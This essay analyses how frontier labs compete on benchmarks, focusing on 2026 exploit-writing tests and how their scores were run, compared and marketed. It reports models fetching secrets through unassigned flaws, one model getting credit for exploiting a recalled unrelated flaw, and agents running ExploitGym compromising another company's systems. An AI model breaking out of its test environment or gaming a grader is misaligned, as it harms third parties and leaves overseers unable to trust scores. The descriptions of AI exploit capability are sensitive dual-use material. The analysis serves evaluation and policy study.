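- c is the cost of the developer's total investment.
- Σ means a sum, over all rivals or over all k.

Raman and colleagues model a developer as maximizing its average chance of beating its rivals, with some capabilities counting for more than others, minus its spending. They use this win rate as a simple stand-in for caring about performance relative to rivals, and do not assume that labs literally try to top a particular leaderboard.

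They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of investments from which no developer could gain by changing its own. If all developers have the same production function, there is an equilibrium in which they all build identical capabilities. If two developers have slightly different production functions, their capability profiles will be slightly different. The measure of similarity, H, is the cosine of the angle between their lists of capability levels. It equals 1 when the two have the same relative strengths, even if one is better at everything. Raman and colleagues prove that

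H ≥ 1 − constant × (ε/m)² × (1 + L/μ)²

Here ε (epsilon) is the largest difference between the two production functions, m is a minimum for the developers' overall capability, L is how sharply capabilities respond to investment, and μ (mu) is how stable the equilibrium is. Halving ε cuts the permitted difference between the developers' capability profiles to about a quarter. If the equilibrium is unstable, μ is small and the result guarantees very little.

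Frontier labs plausibly use similar methods, partly because vendors sell the same training environments to several of them. But Raman and colleagues did not measure any lab's production function, so we cannot infer from the theorem how similar real labs should be.

Labs can also arrive at similar models through different methods. In one example, two developers have very different production functions, and each puts all its money into a different input. Both inputs mainly raise the second capability, which carries 65% of the weight. The developers reach capability levels of about (0.022, 0.326) and (0.021, 0.292), which are almost perfectly proportional. In the same way, two labs could reach similar coding scores, one through better pretraining data and the other through more reinforcement learning.

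### When labs keep to their strengths

Another example from Raman and colleagues has the opposite outcome. Two developers compete on two equally weighted capabilities. An investment of x in the first capability produces a₁·log(1 + x) for developer 1 and a₂·log(1 + x) for developer 2. For the second capability, the multipliers are b₁ and b₂. They set a₁ = b₂ = 1 and a₂ = b₁ = 1/4, so developer 1 is four times as productive as developer 2 in the first capability and a quarter as productive in the second. Investing a total of s across the two capabilities costs a developer s/18.

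In equilibrium, developer 1 invests 1 unit in the first capability and nothing in the second, and developer 2 does the reverse. Each wins two thirds of comparisons on the capability it invests in. At the margin, more investment there would raise its win rate by 1/18 per unit, which equals the cost per unit. Investing in its rival's capability would raise its win rate by only 1/36 per unit, so it invests nothing there.

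Developers specialise this way only while investment is fairly expensive. Each extra unit of investment in a developer's stronger field adds less than the one before, so a developer with more to spend eventually gains more by investing in its weaker field. If the cost per unit in the example fell from 1/18 to below 1/50, each developer would start investing in the other's field as well. Complete specialisation should therefore become rarer as labs get richer and computing gets cheaper, even if labs keep their relative advantages.

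The developers in the example would also be better off if neither invested, because each wins half of all comparisons whether both invest or neither does. Their users benefit from the better models, but the developers' own gains mostly cancel out.

Real contests may not settle down like this. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) studies developers whose reward depends only on their rank, and proves that current benchmarks generally leave them with no equilibrium. When two labs are nearly level, the one behind can move ahead with a little training aimed at the benchmark, and the other then has the same reason to respond. Raman and colleagues avoid this by letting the chance of winning rise smoothly with a lead, but they show that their game can also lose its equilibrium if a tiny lead wins almost every comparison. The weeks around a flagship launch, when first place can change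 within days, look more like Chen and colleagues' contest. Over several years, a gradually rising win rate seems more realistic, since customers don't all switch to whichever model is one point ahead.

More competition does not necessarily produce more variety. *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) describes two platforms that each choose which model to offer their users. When a model that is strong for everyone becomes available, both platforms can end up choosing it, which leaves users with minority needs worse off. The platforms choose among finished models rather than train them, so the result is only indirectly relevant to what labs build.

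### What the leaderboard data show

Raman and colleagues compared their theory with LM Arena ratings of 422 models from 59 organisations, covering March 2024 to September 2026. They used eight categories that were available throughout: coding, maths, hard prompts, instruction following, creative writing, longer queries, multi-turn conversations and English. None of these covers security skills.

Developers have moved closer together in overall performance. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leading model and the 10th-ranked model fell by 53%, the gap to the 20th by 61%, and the gap to the 50th by 66%. The growth of the leaderboard may explain some of this, because a given rank moves closer to the top whenever more models join. But the narrowing isn't just the result of a few developers releasing more models, because the number of different developers within 100 points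 of the leader rose 2.4-fold (a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons). Smaller gaps could also partly mean that voters find it harder to tell good answers apart, as happens when a conventional benchmark saturates.

Raman and colleagues found no common profile of relative strengths across developers. They took each developer's best model and removed the effects of its overall strength and of each category's difficulty. After this adjustment, the average similarity between two developers was −0.048, almost the same as the −0.051 they got by shuffling the results at random. But some developers did resemble each other. Google and Meta were relatively strong in creative writing and multi-turn conversations, while OpenAI and Anthropic were relatively strong in instruction following and longer queries.

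Some strengths and weaknesses also lasted. Of 104 combinations of a developer and a category, 29 stayed either above or below the expected level in every quarter. For instance, Anthropic was always relatively weak in English, and Cohere was always relatively strong in creative writing. If the differences were random each quarter, we would expect almost none to last that long. But the quarters aren't independent, because a developer's best model may stay the same for several months and its successor often behaves similarly. The overall size of the differences grew at first and then shrank, so developers have recently become less specialised.

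Raman and colleagues also looked at 106 occasions when one of 12 developers replaced its best model. In each category, they compared how far the old model trailed the best rival with how much the new model improved. An extra 10 points of lag went with an extra 4.8 points of improvement (a catch-up coefficient of 0.48). The coefficient was positive for 10 of the 12 developers.

Noise can produce part of such a pattern, because a model that gets an unluckily low rating will seem further behind than it is, and its successor will seem to have improved more than it did. Raman and colleagues corrected for this, which only reduced the estimate from 0.487 to 0.480. They also split 116,257 Arena votes into two random halves and found that noise alone would produce a false catch-up of about 0.10. Neither check addresses the bias that comes from having only about nine releases per developer. The regression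 gives each developer its own baseline in each category, so it mostly compares a developer's current lag with its usual lag, and with so few releases, estimates of this type tend to exaggerate the return to normal. The catch-up is probably real but smaller than 0.48.

Labs can also catch up without copying rivals. When Raman and colleagues separated a developer's own weakness from its best rival's strength, only the weakness predicted anything. The estimated effect of a stronger rival was −0.078 with a standard error of 0.116, so any positive effect is probably small. If labs mainly picked targets by watching the leader in each category, we would expect a clearly positive effect. The simplest explanation is that improvement is easiest where a model is bad. A lab could find those areas through a leaderboard, customers' complaints or its own tests.

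Raman and colleagues matched Arena ratings to traffic on OpenRouter, a service that provides access to many companies' models. Models within 150 points of the Arena leader received 70% of the tokens. Use also became less concentrated. Between January 2025 and August 2026, the effective number of model developers (the number of equally popular developers that would produce the same concentration) rose 2.7-fold. This fits a market in which several good models suit different customers, but it also fits one in which customers see little difference and choose on price. OpenRouter handles only a fraction of AI use, and some of its traffic goes to models that software picks automatically.

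Raman and colleagues say their results do not establish that evaluation caused these patterns. Competition and model development change together, and there is no comparison group of unranked labs. The labs might have converged even without leaderboards, because they read the same research and serve many of the same customers.

### One general ability or many separate ones

Labs with different priorities might still end up with similar scores if improving a model in one area improves it in all the others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for such a general ability using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that explain the most variation between models. The largest component explained about half of the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, so a model that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on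 the rest.

A second component was much smaller and only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at agent tasks but relatively poor at vision and advanced maths. The five highest were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, which is why Epoch AI calls the component "Claudiness".

A large general component could come from one underlying ability, which Epoch AI calls the "deep" world, or from separate work on each ability, which it calls the "contingent" world. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced maths as a by-product. The labs' heavy spending on specialised training data also supports the contingent explanation, but not conclusively, because skills learned from that data might still carry over to other tasks.

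The analysis may overstate the general component. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so scores rise together in any collection that spans several years. Epoch AI also filled in missing scores from those of similar models, which could make the results look more uniform. The analysis dates from after the release of Gemini 3, and its most Claude-like models are from 2024 and 2025, so it is weak evidence about the labs' relative strengths in late 2026.

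Epoch AI's finding also appears to conflict with the Arena data. Epoch AI put OpenAI and Anthropic at opposite ends of its second component, while Raman and colleagues put them in the same group, probably because the two analyses used different tests. Arena's eight categories don't include vision or long agent tasks, where Epoch AI found the biggest differences. Two labs can look alike on one set of tests and specialised on another, so no leaderboard can show whether they are pursuing the same capabilities in general.

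### Who decides what counts

In the contest theory, the weights are simply given. In practice, someone chooses which tests to build and which results to publicise, and labs have an interest in those choices. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, add this to a model of benchmark scores. A firm can spend effort to influence a test, and the weight on each question becomes

original weight + λ × influence effort × (1 if the question favours the firm, otherwise 0)

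where λ (lambda) is how open the test's design is to influence. The firm gains by shifting weight towards its own strengths, and it gains more when scores have larger consequences or when λ is larger. Esposito and Zhang think the main route is the choice of questions, since a firm need not adjust any numbers if it can decide which abilities a test includes and when to retire it.

This proposition follows almost directly from its assumptions, and it does not measure how often firms influence benchmarks. Some evidence suggests that they have the opportunity. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and several developers advertise their models with benchmarks they helped to write. These tests may still measure something useful. But a lab that promotes a test of its own speciality also gives its rivals a new target, so its attempt to stand out could end with every lab working on the same skill.

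The existing weights do not seem to reflect careful judgement about what people need. Haupt and colleagues compared a standard set of test questions with a survey of 1,500 workers about which tasks they wanted AI to take over and where they wanted to stay involved. The questions rarely matched the work that people wanted improved, and the maths questions were an especially poor match. Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that workers' wishes are only one measure of value. Maths may also help with other skills.

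In Raman and colleagues' theory, each developer gains more from improving a capability when evaluators put more weight on it, all else equal. A rival's response depends on how far behind it is. The table shows the equilibrium investments in the two-developer example after the weight on the first capability rises from 50% to 75%. It also includes a version in which developer 2 is half as productive as developer 1 in that capability, rather than a quarter as productive.

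| Investment | Equal weights | 75% weight, developer 2 a quarter as productive | 75% weight, developer 2 half as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer 1, first capability | 1 | 1.67 | 1.82 |
| Developer 2, first capability | 0 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Developer 2, second capability | 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

A developer that is far behind leaves the newly weighted capability to its rival and cuts its investment in the other one, because it now counts for less. A developer that is closer moves most of its effort into the newly weighted capability, which also leads its rival to invest slightly more. Frontier labs use similar training methods and have plenty of money, so the second case probably describes them better. In both cases, work on the capability that now counts for less falls by almost 90%.

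*Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, proves that a fixed, published set of tests that misses some tasks cannot guarantee the best result for society, because a developer can safely ignore the missing tasks. This is a worst-case result, and the loss could be small if skills carry over from tested tasks to untested ones, as in the scenario Epoch AI calls "deep".

In 2026, exploit benchmarks put new weight on models' ability to exploit security vulnerabilities. If the theory is right, labs with strong coding models should respond quickly, because they could improve their scores with relatively little effort. The Arena data have no security category, so they can't be used to test this prediction.

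## How did exploit writing become something labs are scored on?

Exploit writing is easier to grade automatically than most skilled work. A tester hides a secret string in a computer system, where nobody can read it without running unauthorised code, and tells the model to fetch it. A model that submits the right string has broken in, so no security expert has to read the attempt. The test software generates a new string for every run, so the model can't remember or guess it.

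Other security work is harder to grade. Writing a good vulnerability report, for example, requires judging how serious a flaw is and explaining it clearly. In August 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it had trained for exploit development and advanced security research. The Hacker News (2026) reported that it beat OpenAI's general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on an exploit benchmark but did worse on an open-ended test of finding and reporting flaws. OpenAI attributed the worse result partly to shorter, less detailed reports. We would expect this if rewarding a measurable task crowds out a less measurable one, although a single model is weak evidence.

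Lee and Brumley write in *ExploitBench* (2026) that developers increasingly use benchmarks to supply rewards for reinforcement learning. They designed their own exploit test so that the same setup works for training and evaluation.

### Puzzles and crashes

The older tests follow the format of "capture the flag" contests, in which human hackers look for hidden strings in systems built for the purpose. Cybench has 40 puzzles from four professional-level contests, and a model's score is the share it solves without guidance.

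CyberGym uses real software instead of puzzles, with 1,507 known vulnerabilities in 188 projects. The model reads a description of a flaw and has to write an input that crashes the program but not the patched version. The second condition helps show that the model hit the right flaw.

The best score in the original CyberGym study was about 20%, according to Lee and Brumley. In June 2026, Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reported 85.6% for OpenAI's specialised model and 83.8% for Anthropic's, a gap of about 27 tasks. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI considers both Cybench and CyberGym essentially saturated. About 5% of CyberGym's descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, which would cap scores at about 95%, and Epoch AI suspects the true ceiling is lower. OpenAI has also stopped using two older tests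 for dangerous hacking skills because its models had saturated them.

Most crashes only stop the program. An attacker has to take several more steps to turn a crash into control of the computer, and the tests that appeared in 2026 measure those steps.

### The tests of May 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected security teams and software providers through a programme called Project Glasswing. It did not release the model more widely, largely because of its ability to write exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), an article by Anthropic researchers, reports that no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure that ability at the time. Two harder benchmarks appeared within weeks.

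ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and many other programs. The model gets the flawed software, a short description and the patch, and has 300 turns, each with some thinking and one use of a tool. V8's normal defences stay on. Lee and Brumley divide exploitation into 16 abilities in five tiers, and a program checks each ability. They gave every model three attempts per flaw and counted an ability if the model showed it in any attempt. The table shows on how many of the 41 flaws selected models reached each stage listed.

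| Model | Reached the flawed code | Triggered the flaw | Gained some control inside V8's sandbox | Got past the sandbox | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sandbox keeps a flaw in V8 from spreading to the rest of the program. A pass-or-fail test would have given every model except Mythos Preview a zero and hidden the large difference between Haiku and Gemini. GPT-5.5 did complete one full exploit, though, when Lee and Brumley ran it in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. Extra prompts during the task helped some models and hurt others. Mythos Preview completed 18 full exploits without them and 16 with them. Cheng and colleagues counted a success in either version of the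 test, which brought its total to 21.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is much larger, with 898 real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The model gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch. It has one two-hour attempt, and partial progress earns nothing. Standard defences were off in the main experiment.

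Models often fetched the secret through a flaw other than the assigned one, so Wang and colleagues had an AI judge read each successful attempt and counted only those that used the assigned flaw. They later reran the successful tasks with defences on.

| Model | Fetched the secret | Used the assigned flaw (official score) | Succeeded again with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
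| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |

Mythos Preview came first on all three measures, but the size of its lead depended on the scoring rule. It beat GPT-5.5 by 31% on the official score and by only 8% on secrets fetched. With defences on, it succeeded more than twice as often as GPT-5.5. However, GPT-5.5 exploited more kernel flaws, 22 to Mythos Preview's 12.

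A model can score low for reasons other than a lack of skill. Claude Opus 4.7 did worse than the older Opus 4.6, and Wang and colleagues found that it often stopped early because it assessed the flaw as impossible to exploit. It may sometimes have been right. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that they think only 60–70% of the flaws allow a full exploit even with defences off. Scores also depended on the time allowed. Given six hours, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks long after two hours.

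SCONE-bench measures exploits by how much money they take. Its targets are smart contracts, blockchain programs that hold and transfer funds. Anthropic developed it with MATS, a research training programme, from 405 contracts that real attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. The model has to find the flaw itself and take as much money as it can in a simulation. For the May 2026 results, Cheng and colleagues used 12 contracts whose exploits became public after the models' training data ended, and counted the best of eight attempts. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took a simulated $35 million, $15 million more than the next-best model.

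Cheng and colleagues calculate that the money taken by Anthropic's models has doubled every 0.7 months since Claude Opus 4.5, compared with every 1.1 months for earlier models. These doubling times are a poor measure of how fast exploit skill is growing. There are only 12 contracts, so exploiting one that holds a lot of money can change the total dramatically. Once a model has exploited every contract, it can improve only by taking more from each. The published chart covers only Anthropic's models, so it does not show that Anthropic leads other labs.

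### Why the later scores are not comparable

Published ExploitGym scores rose quickly after May, but part of the rise came from changes in how labs ran the test.

| Published in 2026 | Model | Score | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Claude Mythos Preview | 17.5% | 898 tasks, two hours |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 13.4% | 898 tasks, two hours |
| June | GPT-5.5 | 25.95% | Unclear |
| June | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 39.5% | Unclear |
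| September | GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | 869 tasks, no time limit |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% | 869 tasks, no time limit |
| November | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 32.1% | Unclear |
| November | GPT-6 Cyber | 48.5% | Unclear |

GPT-5.5's score almost doubled between May and June, although the model's name stayed the same. Comparing Mythos Preview's 17.5% (157 tasks) with Astra's 42.4% therefore overstates how much models improved.

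OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the September tests used a revised version of the benchmark, which keeps the test environment offline to make it harder to cheat or break out. OpenAI had good reason to use it, since agents running ExploitGym had earlier compromised another company's systems. The stricter version may also explain why GPT-5.6-Cyber has a lower score than GPT-5.5-Cyber in the table, although The Hacker News reported in August that GPT-5.6-Cyber was the better of the two on this benchmark.

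The fairest comparison is between Astra and Sol, which OpenAI ran under the same conditions, and Astra leads by 12 percentage points. Comparisons with Anthropic are less certain. OpenAI lists 30.4% for Claude Fable 5.1, but it lifted a six-hour time limit for its own models. OpenAI says this made little difference because its models work quickly. If Anthropic's model ran under the limit, its score may have suffered more than OpenAI's would have, given how long Mythos Preview kept making progress in May.

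GPT-6 Cyber's 48.5% comes from Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), which doesn't give the test settings. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Cyber beat Astra on most cybersecurity tasks, so it is probably better, but the six-point gap is approximate. If about 65% of the tasks are possible, Astra solved roughly two thirds of those and GPT-6 Cyber three quarters. Scores on ExploitGym could then stop rising well before they get near 100%.

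The results on ExploitBench seem different. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* says ExploitBench is harder than ExploitGym because more defences are turned on, yet Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym.

The scoring rules explain much of this. On ExploitBench, OpenAI gave Astra five attempts per flaw and combined the results. The model also sees the patch for each flaw, and researchers know or strongly suspect that each flaw is exploitable. ExploitGym withholds the patch and includes perhaps 300 flaws that nobody can exploit.

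ExploitBench gives partial credit. For each flaw, a model gets credit for the share of the 16 abilities it shows, or full credit if it runs its own code. GPT-5.6 Sol's 78.5% is therefore not the share of flaws it exploited. Astra scored 100% by running its own code in all 41 tasks, compared with 18 for Mythos Preview in three attempts.

OpenAI itself suspects that the 100% is inflated, because the flaws have been public for some time and Astra's training data may have included information about them. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different one in the same software and exploited that instead. ExploitBench still gave it full credit, while ExploitGym's judge would probably have rejected the attempt. Lee and Brumley prefer automatic checks because an AI judge can be inconsistent, but their check for code execution establishes only that the model ran its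 own code, not which flaw it exploited.

To reduce contamination, OpenAI built a private version from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. Contamination is only one possible reason for the drop from 100%, because the new test counts only full exploits, includes complete releases of Chrome and may contain flaws that nobody can exploit. Sol's score is also misleadingly low, since OpenAI says in a footnote that Sol reached 11.5% when fewer runs hit the 300-turn limit. With that result, Astra's score is about three and a half times Sol's, rather than seven times.

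### From safety report to launch announcement

Labs first measured hacking skills mainly to find out whether a model was dangerous. Under OpenAI's safety framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities it tests for, a model reaches the "Critical" threshold if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI must then add safeguards, even for use inside the company. Anthropic likewise cited Mythos Preview's exploits as a reason for restricting access to the model.

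By June, the same ability had become a selling point. When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5, it said the model had "the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world". OpenAI later announced GPT-5.6 Sol and said it was competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while using about a third as many output tokens.

GPT-6 Astra's perfect ExploitBench score served both purposes within days. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave it as part of the evidence that the model had reached the Critical threshold, and said that OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen its protections. Two days later, the launch announcement put the 100% in its opening paragraphs, next to records in mathematics and puzzle-solving. Further down, a table set Astra's cybersecurity results beside Anthropic's:

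| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 30.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 30.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 22.0% |

Publishing such scores is useful because governments and security teams need to know what models can do, and a lab that kept a dangerous ability secret would deserve criticism. But a lab has to spend time and money when its safety report shows a high score, whereas putting that score in a launch table may win it customers. Once rivals appear in the same table, a lab that holds back on exploit writing looks as if it has fallen behind.

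Most customers cannot use the ability these scores measure. OpenAI tested Astra without its production safeguards, and the version it launched refuses to write working exploits. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Fable 5's safeguards stopped it from making any progress on exploit tasks. The ExploitGym scores listed under Fable's name come from Mythos, which has fewer safeguards.

The ability to write exploits has a smaller market of its own. Labs give less restricted models to approved defenders, who can use exploits to see which flaws most urgently need fixing. OpenAI sells GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers of Daybreak, its programme for such users. For everyone else, a high exploit score may serve as an advertisement for general programming skill, but no lab has said this is why it publishes the scores.

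OpenAI quickly caught up with Anthropic, which had released Mythos Preview to its partners in April. By September, OpenAI's Astra had solved all 41 ExploitBench tasks. Raman and colleagues' contest theory predicts this response when labs have similar skills. But OpenAI would also have caught up without any benchmark if getting better at coding made its models better at writing exploits.

### The labs' part in the benchmarks

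ExploitGym has 16 authors, of whom three work at Google, two at Anthropic and two at OpenAI. According to the paper, the academic authors designed the benchmark and the experiments, while the companies commented on the design, arranged access to models and helped run some of the tests. Two of the authors, Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, also co-wrote the Anthropic article presenting Mythos Preview's results.

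Anthropic ran the ExploitGym trials of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. It also ran every Claude model on ExploitBench and sent the transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified the results. Anthropic created SCONE-bench, ran it and reported the scores.

Outsiders would have struggled to do this without the labs. Mythos Preview was not on sale, and public models block most exploit requests. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's standard filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters stopped every attempt, so an independent test under those conditions would have measured the filters rather than the model.

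Still, the labs' involvement led to some unequal treatment of the models. Wang and colleagues write that Mythos Preview received an additional file with adjusted instructions. Cheng and colleagues say that all models ran with identical prompts, but this claim appears to be wrong.

The judging also differed. For most models, Wang and colleagues used two AI judges, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, and people settled disagreements. For the trials that Anthropic ran, they used only the Anthropic judge. When experts checked a sample, this judge had wrongly approved 2 of the 28 exploits that used an unrelated flaw. At that rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes should not count, far fewer than its lead of 37 over GPT-5.5. It is harder to say how much the extra instructions helped.

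Labs also change benchmarks after publication. OpenAI found that the public grader for SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in JavaScript engines, often could not determine whether a model had found the right flaw. It built a replacement and reported the improvement to the benchmark's maintainer. Heavy users of a benchmark are well placed to find such faults, but they are also more likely to look for the ones that lower their own scores, so a lab could skew a test without meaning to.

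### Was Mythos overhyped?

Some critics thought Anthropic had exaggerated what Mythos Preview could do. One argument was that GPT-5.5 had similar scores and its general release had not led to a catastrophe.

The UK's AI Security Institute tests whether models can complete whole attacks on simulated networks, which requires much more than a single exploit. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company in 3 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. No earlier model had completed it. The one-run difference could easily be due to chance, and GPT-5.5 did better on a range of capture-the-flag tasks.

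Epoch AI found two reasons for the confusion. Some evaluators had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which was much weaker than the one Anthropic's partners received in April. Several of the benchmarks were also close to saturation, so they could not show much of a difference. When the institute tested the April version, the model completed a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, while all other models failed every time.

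Epoch AI then combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). This is good evidence of a jump in exploit writing, but its size is uncertain. Much of the evidence comes from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, SCONE-bench and the AI Security Institute's simulated attacks. Anthropic ran its own models on the first three, so the institute's results are especially valuable as an independent check.

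Anthropic had also claimed a leap in finding vulnerabilities, and critics have a stronger case against that claim. There was no unsaturated public benchmark for that skill. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 average. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the organisations may have found more flaws simply because they searched much harder. The security start-up AISLE also reported that small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to show off Mythos Preview.

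The best-known complaint came from the lead maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl and raised four false alarms, and the maintainer saw "no evidence" that it found problems at a more advanced level than earlier tools had. This result doesn't measure exploit writing, and it is only weak evidence against a dramatic advance in finding flaws, because other AI tools had already searched curl's code and few flaws may have been left.

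Later experience with Firefox suggests the opposite. Several generations of frontier models had already helped secure the browser by November, when GPT-6 Cyber found 81 more flaws that Mozilla, Firefox's maker, rated highly severe. Earlier AI searches had evidently missed a lot, at least in Firefox. But OpenAI used a newer model than Mythos Preview and may have spent more on the search.

A good exploit score is also not a forecast of successful attacks. Lee and Brumley warn against reading ExploitBench that way, because its tasks start from a known flaw and an exact copy of the target. A real attacker may not know which version a victim runs, and has to avoid detection and keep access after breaking in, none of which ExploitBench measures. In ExploitGym, standard defences blocked more than 70% of Mythos Preview's successful exploits.

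The private tests of Astra come closer to real conditions. The security company Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. It solved 86, compared with 34 for Sol, but neither model broke into a fully hardened target or solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI's own experts asked Astra to break into a well-protected browser, with up to 64 subagents and no hints. After 29 hours it had a working exploit, but the experts found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official release. The difference from Irregular's result may come from the choice of targets or from how much time and computing Astra had. Astra is unlikely to have memorised the browser exploit, because it used previously unknown flaws.

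## Did labs aim at exploit writing, or did it come with better coding?

Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview picked up its security skills from general training, while OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.3-Codex directly to find vulnerabilities. Both accounts could be true, since they concern different models, and finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills.

If exploit writing is a by-product of coding, it should improve roughly in step with coding, even in models that nobody trained on security tasks. If labs aimed at it, we should see specialised training, specialised models, and gains on security tasks that better coding can't explain. Exploit writing may also have started as a by-product and become a target once labs saw its value. In that case, gains without specialised training should come first, and the specialised training later.

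### Gains that came with coding

Exploit writing requires many skills that coding agents already use. Wang and colleagues say it takes close reasoning about how a program behaves while it runs and steady progress over a long task. An agent that tracks down a crash in a large program does much of the same work, although it then fixes the bug instead of exploiting it.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the April announcement of Mythos Preview, attributed the model's security skills to its strength in agentic coding and reasoning. Anthropic's security researchers said these skills resulted from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks.

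OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) gave a similar explanation four months earlier. OpenAI said that general improvements in its models were carrying over to cybersecurity. Scores on professional-level capture-the-flag puzzles had jumped with each of three models it tuned for coding: GPT-5-Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex.

Labs have plenty of reasons to improve coding besides exploit writing. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.3-Codex beat Anthropic's "just-released" Claude Opus 4.6 by 12 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* quotes two dozen early customers, and about half of them talk about programming. Some, such as Cursor and Lovable, make coding tools that run on Claude. The launch posts don't give revenue from coding, but they make it fairly clear that the labs are competing for customers who write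 software. Better coding also speeds up the labs' own work. OpenAI used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to debug that model's training and manage its deployment.

Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, is a useful test of the by-product explanation because Anthropic says it "intentionally avoided" training that model or its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on cyber tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 compares both models with Claude Mythos 5, its strongest security model at the time. Anthropic ran the evaluations itself, with safeguards off.

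| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147: full exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| ExploitBench: full exploits, all attempts combined | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: full exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| CyScenarioBench: attack scenarios completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

The Firefox test starts from known crashes in the browser's JavaScript engine and leaves out some of the browser's usual defences. In OSS-Fuzz, the model has to find a flaw in open-source software before exploiting it.

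Opus 5 wrote six times as many Firefox exploits as Opus 4.8. If Anthropic's account of the training is right, general improvement was enough to produce that jump. But not every model reaches this level of skill. Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model that Anthropic says it also did not optimise for security, completed no full exploits on ExploitBench.

Opus 5 was about as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws and matched or beat it on many tests outside security, but it was clearly worse at writing exploits. This gap is harder to interpret. Targeted training of Mythos 5 would explain it, but the launch post for Opus 5 does not say whether Anthropic did any. A difference in size could also explain it. Opus 5 is probably smaller, since it costs half as much to use as Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards. If Anthropic's description of Mythos Preview is accurate, that model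 is evidence that a lab can get strong exploit skills without targeted training.

The difference mattered less in the UK AI Security Institute's tests of whole attacks on simulated networks. An earlier snapshot of Opus 5 completed one of these attacks in 8 of 10 attempts. The institute judged that snapshot about as capable as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview at attacking small, weakly defended company networks from the inside.

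Outsiders can't check any of these statements about training, and a company may prefer to describe a dangerous ability as an accident. Even an honest lab would have trouble separating training for exploit writing from training for coding, since fixing a memory error is ordinary programming but also teaches a model how memory errors work.

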